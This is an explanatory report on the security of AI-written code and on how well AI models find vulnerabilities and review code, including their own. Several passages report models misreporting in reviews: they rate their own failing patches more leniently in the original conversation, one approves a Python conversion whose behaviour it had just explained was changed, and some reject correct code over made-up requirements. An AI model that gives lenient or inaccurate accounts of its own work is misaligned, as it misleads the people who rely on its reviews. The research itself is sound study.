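*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, a July 2026 study of office scripts, comes closest to imitating how someone like a salesperson would get code from an AI. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each wrote three scripts: one that collects product prices from a website, one that sends personalized emails to a list, and one that sorts new files into folders. The researchers asked for each script once and kept the result uncorrected, as a person in a hurry might. They then had Claude Code review the nine scripts, reasoning that someone who gets code from an AI will probably ask an AI to check it.

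All the scripts did their jobs, and Claude Code, the reviewer, reported vulnerabilities in every one. The second result is weak evidence because the prompt limited Claude Code to five issues per script, and it reported exactly five for each, 45 in total. Identical counts can't distinguish a dangerous script from a fairly safe one, and nobody checked the findings by hand. Some of the 17 kinds of issue that remained after merging, such as code that never runs, are not vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

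The limit also weakens the study's main conclusion, that no platform was safer than another. Each platform began with 15 findings because the reviewer always listed five. After merging, ChatGPT had 13 kinds of flaw, Copilot 14 and Gemini 12, and much larger differences were unlikely. The overlap in the kinds of flaw is better evidence that the models tend to produce the same flaws, though the habits of the reviewer, which was the same for all three, could have produced some of it.

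The danger of a finding depends on how people use the script. The price collector fetches any web address that a user supplies, and the study gives this a severity of 9.3 out of 10 because an attacker could direct it to systems inside the company's network. If an employee runs the script on her own laptop, she supplies the address herself and can already open those systems in her browser. The risk becomes serious if she turns the script into a web page that other people can use.

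The prompts also reflected more expertise than the people they were meant to represent would have. They specified Python 3.10 or later, named two programming libraries and, for the emails, included an instruction to read the password from a separate settings file. Few office workers would know to ask for that, and the instruction may have prevented one of the most common mistakes, leaving a password in the code.

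### Experiments with people

In all of these experiments, researchers or software wrote the requests, and nobody reacted to the code as a user would. The best-known early study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022), also had no users. It gave GitHub Copilot 89 unfinished programs designed to invite serious weaknesses. Copilot produced 1,689 completed programs, and about 40% were vulnerable.

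Two user studies followed, with conflicting results. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, had 47 people work on security-related tasks such as encrypting a message. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Lost at C*, had 58 students program a shopping list in C. The students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without.

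The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Encryption has a few safe methods and many unsafe ones, and a person without an assistant has to look the method up, which may lead them to documentation with warnings. Writing a shopping list in C mostly requires careful memory handling, and students make many mistakes with that even without an assistant. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2024), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, found that among 25 participants, access to Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to the harder problem but made no difference on the easier one. The three studies had small groups and used old assistants, so they are mainly useful as a warning against assuming that AI help always makes code more secure or always makes it less secure.

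The participants in those studies could also program. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* cites two studies of more basic problems among people who can't program or are just learning. Feldman and Anderson (2024) found that non-programmers' successful prompts worked only 42% of the time when resubmitted to the model. Zi and colleagues found that beginning students correctly understood AI-written code in only 32% of cases. The first figure is probably out of date because models have improved, but the second may still hold because newer models write longer programs, which are harder to understand in full.

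The paper concludes from these results that such users have effectively no chance of spotting a vulnerability. That is true of faults that appear only in the code, but it is too broad, because a person who has never programmed could still have noticed that Grok's contact list had no sign-in.

### How the tasks differ from what employees build

Researchers choose tasks where a security mistake is possible, so their failure rates are much higher than the rate for everyday requests, which include harmless changes such as recolouring a chart. If one request in twenty carried a security risk like those in SusVibes and an agent failed 57% of these, only about 3% of all requests would add a vulnerability. Nobody knows the actual proportion of risky requests, and even at a low rate, vulnerabilities accumulate over the many requests used to build an application.

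The SusVibes projects are also far larger than a dashboard. Among Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions, 77% were vulnerable when the original feature was in a single file and 90% were when it spread over more than two files, although the second figure comes from only ten solutions. A small tool may thus be somewhat easier to secure, but the single-file rate is still high.

The wording also differs. The AI agent that wrote the SusVibes requests was told to assume an expert reader and to name the technical interfaces that the tests needed, whereas the salesperson would ask for "a box where I can search for a customer". It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A vague request leaves more decisions to the model, but in the replay by Deng and colleagues, a detailed technical prompt brought back more flaws than a short plain one.

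In other respects, the experiments make internal tools look safer than they are. None of the SusVibes or Veracode solutions goes online, so the tests cannot detect whether a platform shares new apps with anyone who has the link.

The tests are also limited on access rules. SusVibes includes access-control flaws, but its tests check who has access against the rule that the historical fix established. The salesperson never stated her company's rule about discounts, so a model with a perfect SusVibes score could still build her a dashboard that breaks it.

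### Whether people do any better

SusVibes can't show whether agents are worse than people at writing secure code. Its tasks are features that a programmer first implemented with a vulnerability, so the human score on the first attempt is zero by design. Fable 5.1's score of 37.4% doesn't mean it writes safer code than those programmers, because the benchmark leaves out the many features they got right.

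In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023) gave Copilot the code that came just before known vulnerabilities written by humans and looked at what it wrote next. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability about 33% of the time and wrote the corrected version about 25% of the time. The remaining answers matched neither, so the study can't give an overall vulnerability rate, but it does show that Copilot doesn't repeat every human error.

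*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared over 500,000 samples in Python and Java. The AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive but contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. In the matched study of real GitHub projects, the difference depended on the programming language, and results from the trials with control groups ranged from a clear harm to a possible benefit. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI-written code is somewhat less secure than code by programmers doing the same task, though the difference varies widely between tasks. Nearly all of this evidence concerns models older than those of 2026.

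Without a coding assistant, the salesperson would have waited for IT or made a spreadsheet, so those are the right comparisons for her tool, not a professional programmer's work. A spreadsheet sent to eleven colleagues also has no access rules, and they can forward it, lose it or keep it after they leave. But a stranger can't open it just by finding a link, because it has no public address.

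## How well AI models find vulnerabilities in code

When a company learns of an unapproved tool, such as a salesperson's AI-generated dashboard, it can give the code to an LLM auditor and soon have a list of suspected flaws. In tests from 2026, LLM auditors found far more known flaws than static analysis tools, including missing permission checks, which static analysis hardly ever detects. But many of the flaws they reported weren't real, and a second run on the same code often produced a different list.

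### From an incoming request to the database

An agent auditing the dashboard would start by listing its files and searching for entry points, the places where a request from a browser reaches the program. One entry point might be the address that opens a customer's page. The agent then follows the customer number in that address from function to function until it reaches a sensitive operation, in this case the query that fetches the customer's record. If no step limits which customers this user may see, the agent reports a flaw, ideally with the lines of code involved and a request that would demonstrate the flaw.

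In stronger setups, the agent also runs a copy of the program and sends it the request. If an ordinary test account can then open someone else's record, the flaw is very probably real. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the flaw doesn't exist, because the agent may have set up the copy incorrectly.

Static analysis follows rules that people write in advance. A rule for SQL injection names the functions that read a user's input and the functions that run database commands, and the tool reports any path between them that lacks a safeguard. The same rule works for every program in that language. A missing permission check is much harder to describe in advance because the right check differs from program to program. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page that shows any invoice to any signed-in user. This is a serious flaw if each invoice belongs to one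 account, but it is correct if all users share the invoices.

Duarte and colleagues collected 30 access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications, all published in 2025 or later. The widely used static analyzers CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them, although Semgrep alone produced 6,398 reports about the same code. The researchers' own system, ABSENTIA, found 19. Its agents examine one route at a time. A route is an address combined with an action, such as reading or deleting. For each route, the agents work out what it should guarantee and look for a request that would break that guarantee.

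### Recall and precision on known flaws

Earlier research often gave a model a single function and asked whether it was vulnerable. Since the relevant check may be in another file, the model frequently had to guess. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on 35 C and C++ projects, each with a known access-control or data-exposure flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 found 9 of the flaws when it saw each function alone, and 20 when the researchers' system chose the functions and supplied related code and a summary of what the project has to protect.

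By September 2025, coding agents could search a whole application themselves, but most of what they reported was wrong. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes a test by Semgrep, the company behind the code analyzer of the same name. Semgrep had the two agents look for six kinds of flaw in 11 open-source web applications, and its staff checked all 445 reports by hand. The agents found 67 real vulnerabilities between them, but only 14% of Claude Code's reports and 18% of Codex's were correct. For SQL injection, Claude Code was right in only 2 of 38 reports. Semgrep sells a competing kind of tool, and its prompt told the agents that someone had already reported several flaws of the type in question, which may have encouraged them to find some.

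Newer agents do much better. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested two of them on 265 known flaws in real projects. The 155 flaws in Java projects are the more relevant ones here, since the others are memory errors that rarely occur in office tools. They include path traversal, cross-site scripting and two kinds of injection, along with resources that a program fails to release after use. Adding up the results for all five types gives these totals:

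| Tool | Reports | Known flaws found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 382 | 127 of 155 | 82% | 33% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 192 | 99 of 155 | 64% | 52% |
| SpotBugs (static) | 950 | 23 of 155 | 15% | 2% |
| CodeQL (static) | 221 | 22 of 155 | 14% | 10% |
| Semgrep (static) | 2,172 | 7 of 105 | 7% | 0.3% |

Li and colleagues counted every report that didn't match a known flaw as false. Some of those reports may describe real flaws that nobody has published, so true precision is probably higher than measured for all five tools. Measured recall may be too high for the two agents, because the published fixes may have been in their models' training data. *VulContextBench* (2026) also raises this problem.

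Progress since 2025 also looks uneven. Claude Code's precision on path traversal was 14% in Semgrep's test and 37% in this one, but on cross-site scripting it was 16% and 17%. The two tests used different programming languages and different definitions of a correct report, so small differences in precision mean little. The gap between agents and static tools is too large to be explained by how the tests were set up, and the older conclusion that models can't find vulnerabilities in real projects is no longer true.

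### Why direction matters for access control

That comparison does not include broken access control, the most common problem in the applications that Deng and colleagues audited. An agent's results on access control depend heavily on whether it has information about where to look.

Duarte and colleagues asked an agent running the open-weight MiniMax-2.5, the same model that ABSENTIA uses, to audit each application without further direction. It found 3 of the 30 flaws. The applications had a median of 220 routes, and the agent usually stopped long before it had examined them all. It used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed steps and ended the search itself in 24 of the 30 runs. Armillotta and colleagues saw the same effect with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, which found 5 of their 35 flaws when it explored the projects freely and 13 when it also had a list of functions worth checking.

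At the other extreme, *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a single entry point and asked about its access control. The study used 69 pairs of code, each with a version containing a published flaw and the version that fixed it. Claude Code, running a small Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reported a flaw in 92% of the vulnerable versions, and Codex with the same model did so in 97%. CodeQL again found nothing. Semgrep flagged 17% of the vulnerable versions and 16% of the fixed ones, so its reports were almost useless for telling them apart.

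Models scored much lower on two harder tests. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, gave 27 models the name and description of a type of weakness and 15 commands to search a whole project. The models had to name the files that the eventual fix changed. The best, GPT-5.5, had a recall of 22% and a precision of 31%, and for 38% of the 500 flaws no model named a single correct file. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VulnGym*, gave agents the published description of each flaw. The best agent identified both the entry point and the sensitive operation in only seven of the 31 hardest cases. Both locations had to be within five lines of the reference answer. The agents ran open-weight models, so a leading commercial model might do considerably better.

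These results are less contradictory than they look. Fifteen commands are very few for exploring an unfamiliar project, and an auditor can understand a flaw correctly while naming a line or file that the benchmark doesn't accept. The salesperson's dashboard might have ten routes, so an agent could examine every one. Auditing it should therefore be closer to Yang and colleagues' test than to searching a large project. Li and colleagues also found that the flaws their agents missed tended to be in longer files.

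Even when a tool is small, agents can misjudge the code they read. Of ABSENTIA's 11 misses, only three came from the system failing to list the route. In the other eight, an agent examined the right route but didn't recognize the flaw. *VulContextBench* similarly describes agents that open the security-critical code but leave it out of their final report.

Some flaws are hard to recognize because the code contains a check that looks right. Yang and colleagues describe one in a business-intelligence platform, where users can delete the access tokens that let other programs sign in for them. Before deleting a token, the program checks whether the user owns it, but it fills in the user's own name as the owner instead of looking up the real one, so the check always passes. The customer list that Grok built for Claroc had a similar fault. When Yang and colleagues deliberately broke 31 real fixes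 in ways like this, Claude Code flagged 27 and Codex 30. Of 32 naturally occurring flaws that involved a misleading check, Claude Code located only 12 and Codex 15. Text placed in code can also mislead an AI reviewer.

### Different findings from the same code

An LLM auditor often gives different reports when run repeatedly on the same code, whereas a static analyzer normally gives the same one. Semgrep's staff ran Claude Code three times on one application with an identical prompt and got 3, 6 and then 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. In tests by Armillotta and colleagues, a flaw that an agent found at least once appeared, on average, in fewer than 60% of that agent's three runs. Their own system, which always examines a fixed set of functions, averaged above 85%.

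Repeating an audit helps find only some of the flaws that a single run misses. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of eight smaller applications, each with one known flaw. It found four of the flaws every time, two sometimes and two never. A single run found 68% of the flaws on average, and all five runs together found 75%. One of the two flaws it always missed was in an application with just 30 routes.

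If the March audit lists a missing check on the customer page and the April audit doesn't, the salesperson may have fixed it, or the auditor may have missed it the second time. Semgrep warns that many tracking systems treat the problem as fixed and close the case.

### Alarms about correct code

A model can also report faults in correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty solution, and asked whether each solution met the written requirement. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to explain its answer and propose a fix. Across the same three prompts, the share of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 2% to zero.

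Asking for an explanation and a repair evidently made the model stricter without making it better at telling good code from bad. The effect was smaller in other models. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 26% to 36% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 26% to 34%. In about half of the wrong rejections that came with a reason, the reason was a logic error that didn't exist, and in another 14% it was a made-up requirement. All five models are old, and the tasks tested correctness, not security, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a current auditor. But people who ask for a security audit nearly always want explanations and fixes, the kind of request that produced the most false alarms here.

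Code that developers have already repaired provides a more direct test of false reports. In Yang and colleagues' pairs, Claude Code still reported a flaw in 12% of the fixed versions and Codex in 23%. Priyanshu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 flagged files in 72% of the projects whose known flaw had been fixed. That figure overstates the rate of false reports, because a large project may contain another flaw of the same type. Granite 4.0 1B, a small model in the same test, made no false reports on fixed code but also found none of the flaws.

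How much a false-alarm rate matters depends on how common real flaws are. Take Claude Code's rates from Yang and colleagues, 92% and 12%, and apply them to 1,000 entry points. If 500 are vulnerable, the agent flags 460 of those and 60 of the safe ones, so 88% of its reports are real. If only 20 are vulnerable, it flags about 18 of them and 118 safe ones, and precision drops to 13%. An auditor should therefore look more precise on a dashboard that nobody has ever reviewed than on a program that experts have checked for years. (Code that has just been repaired may also be harder to judge than ordinary safe code, which would make the second figure too pessimistic.)

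Testing each suspected flaw removes many false alarms. ABSENTIA only reads code, and a second, stronger model confirmed 51% of its findings. Similarly, 56% of candidates survived validation in the audit by Deng and colleagues. An auditor that can run the program doesn't have to pass the roughly half of findings that fail these checks on to a person.

### What newer models have found in real software

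Yang and colleagues ran their system, FLINT, on 57 popular open-source applications and found 112 access-control vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, in 44 of the applications. They confirmed every one on a local copy, using accounts with the lowest level of access. In 40 of the 112 cases the application had no access check, and in 41 it checked the wrong thing. FLINT uses an AI model only to suggest which line of code protects the data. A conventional program then checks whether that line restricts the particular user's access to the particular record.

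In *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, GitHub's security researchers also report that the company's open-source auditing agent is very effective at finding access-control flaws that let people bypass sign-in or see other users' records. GitHub is assessing its own product, but the result fits Yang and colleagues' findings.

In the most prominent announcement, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser (CSIS, *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*). Anthropic then gave selected organizations access to the model, with up to $100 million in usage credits, to secure their own software. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

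Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates two abilities that the announcement combined. These are finding a flaw and exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to break in. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting flaws. The practical gain in finding them was unclear, because the organizations had suddenly begun to spend far more on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

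The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports that reading. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. That is a poor ratio of real flaws to false alarms, but curl had few flaws left to find. Curl's maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both said that the model raised few false alarms. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at exploiting flaws, which lets it confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

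For someone auditing internal tools, a lower rate of false alarms may matter more than the ability to find very subtle flaws. The dashboard's worst problem may be a page with no permission check, which models much weaker than Mythos can find. The company lacks people who can tell which reported flaws are real.

Another way to reduce their work is to have a static analyzer search first and AI agents check its reports, as in OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026). This should remove many of the analyzer's false alarms. But if the agents investigate only what the analyzer reports, they will miss the access-control flaws that CodeQL and Semgrep missed in Duarte and colleagues' test.

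### An audit of 500 small tools

Suppose a company discovers 500 small tools with two vulnerabilities each, about the average for the smallest applications that Deng and colleagues audited. An AI auditor with 60% recall and 50% precision would find 600 of the 1,000 vulnerabilities and raise 600 false alarms, leaving people with 1,200 reports to check.

Li and colleagues needed more than 150 hours to examine 355 reports, or about 25 minutes each. At that rate, 1,200 reports would take one person 500 hours, roughly three months of full-time work, not counting repairs. Small tools may be quicker to check than the projects in that study, where reviewers also had to classify the cause of each false alarm. But a reviewer who has never seen a tool may first have to ask its owner what it is for.

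The table compares this auditor with three others. The first three rows use rounded figures from the Java test, and the last is a hypothetical auditor that tests its findings before reporting them:

| Auditor | Recall | Precision | Reports to check | Hours of checking | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to Codex | 60% | 50% | 1,200 | 500 | 400 |
| Similar to Claude Code | 80% | 33% | 2,400 | 1,000 | 200 |
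| Similar to CodeQL | 15% | 10% | 1,500 | 625 | 850 |
| Tests its own findings | 60% | 90% | 667 | 278 | 400 |

The second auditor finds 200 more flaws than the first but takes 500 more hours, or two and a half hours of checking for each additional flaw. The first 600 took 50 minutes each. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what data the tools hold.

The remaining flaws are also spread across many tools. If the first auditor has the same 60% chance of finding each flaw, it finds both flaws in only 36% of the tools. After the company repairs everything the audit found, 320 of the 500 tools still have at least one vulnerability. With 80% recall, the number is 180. A company that labels every audited tool "safe" would be wrong about most of them at 60% recall and more than a third at 80%.

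Yang and colleagues paid 0.19 yuan, or about three US cents, per entry point to run Claude Code with the DeepSeek model. At ten entry points per tool, auditing all 500 tools would cost less than $200. A leading commercial model would cost more, but probably still much less than 500 hours of a security engineer's time.

### What the code does not contain

All of these measurements use flaws that someone has already identified. An auditor of the dashboard would first have to know its access rules, which the salesperson never stated. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) notes that even ordinary web applications seldom come with explicit access rules. An employee's private tool almost never has them, and its only specification may be a few prompts in a personal account.

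Auditors of larger programs can often infer the rule from the rest of the code. FLINT found a flaw in a plugin for the messaging service Mattermost because deleting or editing a comment required the user to own it, while restoring a deleted comment did not. Armillotta and colleagues instead use comparison to remove false alarms. If many similar operations in a project lack the same safeguard, their system treats the omission as normal for that project and drops the report. In their 35 projects, this removed about a quarter of the false alarms without losing a real flaw. But it could drop reports of real flaws in a vibe-coded dashboard, where all the pages may lack a permission check because nobody asked for one.

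Someone who knows the business can supply what is missing, perhaps in one sentence, such as "Regional staff may see only customers in their own region." An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that such facts can help a great deal. When they told the agents which functions in each project reserve and release memory, recall for one type of memory error rose from 68% to 90% for Codex and from 80% to 96% for Claude Code. The gain may differ for access rules, which are a different kind of fact, but in both cases the auditor no longer has to guess something that only people on the project know.

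Code also reveals little about how sensitive the data is. A column called "notes" could hold delivery instructions or remarks about a customer's illness, and the program handles both the same way. An auditor can find out which by checking the records or asking the salesperson, though giving the records to an AI service may create the same problem as her original upload.

Finally, the code may not show how people reach the live copy, because the sharing settings belong to the hosting platform. Yang and colleagues exclude share links and faulty sign-in from FLINT's checks. The auditor's copy of the code may also differ from the running version, particularly if the salesperson has asked for another chart since she exported it.

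## Whether a model can audit code that it or another model wrote

The salesperson can most easily ask the coding assistant that built her dashboard to check it, but that assistant may overlook the kinds of flaws it tends to make. If a model has learned that customer pages normally have no permission check, it may leave the check out of a page it writes and then fail to flag the omission when reviewing the code.

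An auditor's average recall can hide this problem. Suppose a model finds 80% of the flaws in a large test set, and a fifth of those flaws are in code it wrote itself. It could be finding 90% of the flaws in other writers' code and only 40% of those in its own. Someone who relied on the average would expect self-review to miss two of ten flaws in the dashboard, when it would miss six.

A low score in self-review doesn't prove that a model has such a blind spot. The model may review all code poorly, or its flaws may be hard for anyone to find. The score points to a blind spot if it is lower than one would expect from the model's results on other code and from other reviewers' results on its code.

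A model reviewing AI-written code could miss flaws for three reasons. First, it may go easy on its own earlier answer if it reviews the code in the conversation where it wrote it, which a new conversation would prevent. Second, the same model still has the same knowledge and habits in a new conversation, which would be a reason to use a different model. Third, different models may share habits too, because they have learned from much of the same public code. Separate experiments address each cause. Some show a model the same code inside and outside the original conversation, some change which model reviews the code, and some compare the mistakes of many models.

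### The same conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the conversation alone in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had models write patches (changes to existing code) for problems reported in real software projects, and ran the projects' own tests to learn which patches worked. Each model then rated how correct its patch was, either in the conversation where it had written the patch or in a new one where a user presented the patch without naming an author.

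When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it rated the working patch higher in 99% of randomly chosen pairs of one working and one failing patch. That figure fell to 92% when the model rated the patch later in the original conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single answer. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for failing patches. The figure stayed at 99% when Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 that were presented as if Claude had written them, so the layout of the conversation doesn't explain the leniency.

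The 99% is surprisingly good, given how often the models that Jin and Chen tested rejected correct code, so the drop is probably a better guide to other settings than the starting level. The drop is also easy to remedy, since the salesperson can paste her code into a new conversation. She doesn't need to hide where the code came from, because just telling a model that it had written a patch typically changed its ratings by no more than half a point out of ten.

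Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a much smaller effect. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 items (ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then insert five errors into each. Several models searched for the errors, and Song scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

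An auditor with 50% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 55%, and one with 100% precision and 20% recall has an F1 of 33%. No reviewer in Song's study averaged an F1 of even 33%.

Claude's average F1 was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. One possible reason for the small gap is that Claude inserted the errors in separate sessions, so the reviewer in the original conversation wasn't checking for mistakes it had made there. The reviewer in the new conversation also didn't see the original request, which may have made the errors harder to find.

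When Song asked Claude for a second review in the same conversation, F1 fell to 21.7%, significantly below the score in a new conversation. The second request thanked Claude and told it to check once more, especially the parts it had not criticized before. This wording may explain some of the drop, since a reviewer that follows the instruction will leave out of its second list any errors it has already reported.

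In the replay by Deng and colleagues, telling the agent to review its own changes made little difference, which also suggests that review in the original conversation helps only slightly.

### Security flaws that models recognized in their own code

Even in a new conversation, a model might fail to recognize a flaw because it never learned that the code was unsafe. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tested this with 250 programs that five models had written from 50 requests. They used a solver, which can prove mathematically that some input will trigger a fault, and it found proven flaws in 90 of the programs. They then returned these programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. One review timed out. In the other 89, the models recognized 70 programs as vulnerable, or 79%:

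| Model | Own vulnerable programs recognized |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |

So models often detect flaws that they fail to avoid. Telling the same models beforehand to write secure code helped much less, lowering the share of programs with any reported vulnerability from 64.8% to 60.8%. A model may be able to identify a pattern as dangerous but still use it when its task is to make a function work.

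Of the 250 programs, 90 had a proven flaw. That number would have fallen to about 20 if the models had repaired every program they recognized as vulnerable without adding new flaws. Six conventional tools together flagged only two of the 90.

However, all 89 programs were vulnerable, so the experiment can't measure false alarms. A model that called every program unsafe would have scored 89 out of 89. Mistral Large's perfect score could mean that it reviews code well or that it flags code too readily. A model can also correctly call a program vulnerable without identifying the flaw that the solver proved.

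The flaws in the study's programs differ from those an auditor would expect in the dashboard. Sixty-eight of the 90 were written in C, which leaves memory management to the programmer. A typical flawed program multiplies the number of items by the size of each to decide how much memory to reserve. If the result is too large to store as an ordinary number, it wraps around to a small one, and the program reserves too little memory. Office tools in Python or JavaScript seldom have this problem, and none of the study's five categories covered missing permission checks.

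The models are also old, and each reviewed fewer than 20 programs, so their order in the table means little. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, which makes the tool that selected the test programs. The company benefits when other ways of checking code look weak, so the fairly high figure of 79% is more believable than a low one would have been.

The main limit on the blind-spot question is that no model reviewed another model's programs. An outside reviewer might have recognized more or fewer than 70 of the 89.

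### A model that stated the rule and approved the mistake

An auditor also has to check whether a tool computes the right answer. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, tested whether models can catch wrong answers in their own code. They gave 11 models short functions in Python 2, an old version of Python, and asked for Python 3 versions that behaved identically. Twenty of the functions relied on features that work differently in Python 3. Each model converted these 20 functions under three prompts, and 262 of the 660 conversions behaved differently from the original.

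In a separate request, the researchers showed the same model the old and new functions and asked whether the behavior had stayed the same. They didn't tell the model that it had written the new version. It approved 83 of the 262 changes, or 32%.

Most of these approvals involved division. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2, which discards the remainder when dividing whole numbers, but 2.5 in Python 3. To keep the old result, a programmer has to replace the single slash with a double one. An old stock script at the kitchen equipment supplier might use this division to count full pallets. For 150 ovens at 60 to a pallet, it would give 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 after a conversion that left the single slash in place.

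One model left the single-slash division operator in place. In its review, it correctly explained that Python 2 performs whole-number division here and Python 3 doesn't. It then contradicted this by concluding that "the behavior remains the same" because the new code used the same operator.

The model evidently had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it to the code. For someone who can't program, this kind of failure is worse than a vague answer because the accurate explanation makes the wrong verdict more convincing.

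The average of 32% is misleading, because approval rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Three models approved 70 of their 82 changes, while the other eight approved 13 of 180. Reddy and colleagues refer to the models by labels that follow the order of their identifiers. If that order is alphabetical, the three are Claude 3 Haiku, Command R and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all inexpensive models that were more than a year old when the study came out. So self-review may have been a much smaller problem with the better models of the time.

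The study's breakdown by model shows that six models approved none of their own changes, though its text gives the number as five. A zero is hard to interpret alone, because a model that always answered no would also score zero. Still, reviewing ability didn't simply follow writing ability. The model that changed the most functions, doing so in 65% of its attempts, approved none of those changes.

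Some approvals may also have been reasonable, because the researchers counted a result as different even if only its type had changed, such as 2.0 instead of 2. This can matter to another program, but many users would never notice. Ignoring type differences lowers the share of attempts with changed behavior from 39.7% to about 26.7%.

### Whether models favor their own code

Starting a new conversation wouldn't make self-review fair if a model recognized its own code and favored it. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models recognize their own code, using short Python solutions by five models, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. When asked whether they had written a given solution, the models did little better than guessing. Their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, with their own solutions and other models' weighted equally, while guessing gives 50%.

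Most of the models tended to choose the longer solution when they had to pick their own from a pair. Models that write long solutions therefore seemed to recognize their own work, while DeepSeek-V3, which writes short ones, usually chose the other model's solution.

The researchers also asked models which of two solutions was better, without saying who had written them. Only Claude Haiku clearly favored its own. The preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and explanatory notes and renamed variables. A trained classifier could still tell most pairs apart, so the edited code retained traces of its origin that the models didn't use.

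This means favoritism probably doesn't explain most of the failures when a model reviews its own code in a new conversation, at least on small programs. It also suggests that comments and layout may sway a reviewer, regardless of who wrote the code.

Earlier claims of self-preference also need care. As *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a model may score its own answers higher because they really are better. The paper proposes comparing the model's scores with trusted judgments of the same answers. For code, tests can often provide those judgments.

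### Swapping the reviewer

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, came closest to the comparison that the blind-spot question requires. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming contest problems, and each model reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program, either the original draft or a corrected version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

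| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it repaired 21 of the 33 that had failed and broke 6 that had worked. Claude did somewhat better with the same drafts, repairing 26 and breaking 5. On Claude's drafts, each model repaired only 3 of the 10 failures. Claude broke 3 of its own working drafts, and GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's.

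These counts are weak evidence of a blind spot. Claude repaired five more of GPT-5.5's failures than GPT-5.5 did, although the two were equally good at repairing Claude's. But a difference of five tasks could be due to chance, and ten failed drafts are too few for a useful comparison.

The reviewer's strength explains more of the pattern. With GPT-5.5 as reviewer, the pass rate for Claude's drafts fell towards the 71.6% that GPT-5.5 achieved alone, which is consistent with GPT-5.5 sometimes replacing a good draft with a weaker one of its own. In one case that Xiang and colleagues inspected, it rewrote the program, replacing a working method with one that failed. An auditor that only lists problems can't break code this way, although someone may still act on its false alarms.

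The problems tested the correctness of self-contained programs, not their security. The newest models in any of these review experiments are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are older than Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which Endor Labs tested in September. If Fable or Astra makes fewer mistakes, review might not improve its drafts, just as it did not improve Claude's.

### Two reviews by one model or by two

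Song also tested whether two reviews find more errors when they come from different models. One review by Claude in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 inserted errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference.

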